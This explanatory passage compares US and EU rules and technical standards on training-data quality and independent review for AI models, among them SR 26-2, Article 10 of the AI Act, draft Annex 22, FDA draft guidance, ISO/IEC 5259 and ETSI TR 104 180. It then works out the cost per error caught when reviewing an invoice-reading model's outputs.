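The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains. A bank's invoice reader built on a language model would therefore probably fall outside it. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Newsroom America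 reports that the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. An invoice reader would not normally count as high-risk. Under the text adopted in 2024, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. Developers also have to document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so the timetable now in force may differ.

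The EU's draft Annex 22, which inspectors would use to judge drug makers' use of AI in manufacturing, comes closest to the separation of roles described above. Under the July 2025 consultation draft, people who have seen the test data may not help train the model. If a firm is too small to keep these roles separate, they may take part only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data. The draft also discourages the use of generative AI to produce test data or labels, and does not allow language models in critical manufacturing applications. The final text may differ.

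The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA asks companies to define the question and the model's role, assess the risk, plan and carry out tests, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate. Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The draft does not cover drug discovery or internal tasks, such as paperwork, that do not affect patient safety or drug quality.

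Technical standards give teams a shared vocabulary for data quality. The international ISO/IEC 5259 series, published from 2024, covers terms, measures, management requirements and processes for machine-learning data. In 2026 the European standards body ETSI published TR 104 180, a technical report with formulas for 18 metrics. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes a trial on US census data in which about 31% of men and 11% of women counted as high earners. ETSI's report treats this gap as a warning sign of bias. The figures might accurately describe real earnings, though, so a team still has to decide what a poor score means for its own use.

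Researchers are not close to agreeing on metrics for judging synthetic data. SYNTHIA's *Standardizing Trust* describes a review of 188 publications in six areas of the life sciences. The reviewers found 156 metrics, 142 of which appeared in only one area.

The versions described here compare as follows:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Machine-generated data | Independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
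| SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Nobody strictly; aimed mainly at US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excludes generative and agentic models | Recommended |
| AI Act, Article 10 (2024 text) | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Same duties as for other data | Not for the data, though some systems need an outside assessment |
| Annex 22 (July 2025 draft) | Medicine makers, once a final version applies | Discouraged for test data and labels | Separates test data from the people who train the model |
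| FDA guidance (January 2025 draft) | Nobody strictly; aimed at companies submitting evidence on drugs | Must be relevant and reliable, like other data | The FDA assesses the evidence |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Organisations that adopt it or agree to it by contract | Within its general scope | No outside reviewer needed |
| ETSI TR 104 180 (2026) | Nobody | The metrics can score any data set | None |

None of these would require the invoice company to have an outsider check its training data, so the company has to decide how much independent review is worth the cost.

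### When lighter checks are enough

If a review costs *c* per reading, a share *q* of the readings are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *r* of the wrong ones, then

cost per error caught = *c* / (*q* × *r*)

Suppose a review costs €2 and catches 90% of errors. In the first pass, the sum check accepted 305 readings of clean scans, of which 20 were wrong. Reviewing them all would cost €610 and catch 18 errors, or about €34 per error caught. Reviewing the 58 or 59 accepted readings of poor scans would cost about €117 and catch 44 errors, at less than €3 each. The company should almost certainly review the poor scans. Whether it should also review the clean ones depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong date in a searchable archive might waste a minute of someone's time, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier could cost thousands of euros and be hard to recover.

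Lighter checks are often the better choice where errors do little harm and are easy to undo. Independent review takes time, and reviewers who don't know the pipeline may raise objections that don't matter. The company might do more good by spending the review money on better scans. US supervisors have moved in this direction too. FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) explains that a bank's controls should match its size, its complexity and the risk of its models.

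However, an easily fixed error can do more harm once a model is trained on it. A clerk can correct one wrong date in seconds, but a model that learns the mistake may repeat it on thousands of invoices and pass it to the next model. The company should consider that risk when it decides which readings to review. It can reasonably skip independent review of low-risk readings, but it should still keep full records and audit a small random sample. Records take up little storage, and without them the company could not undo an error that had reached a model.
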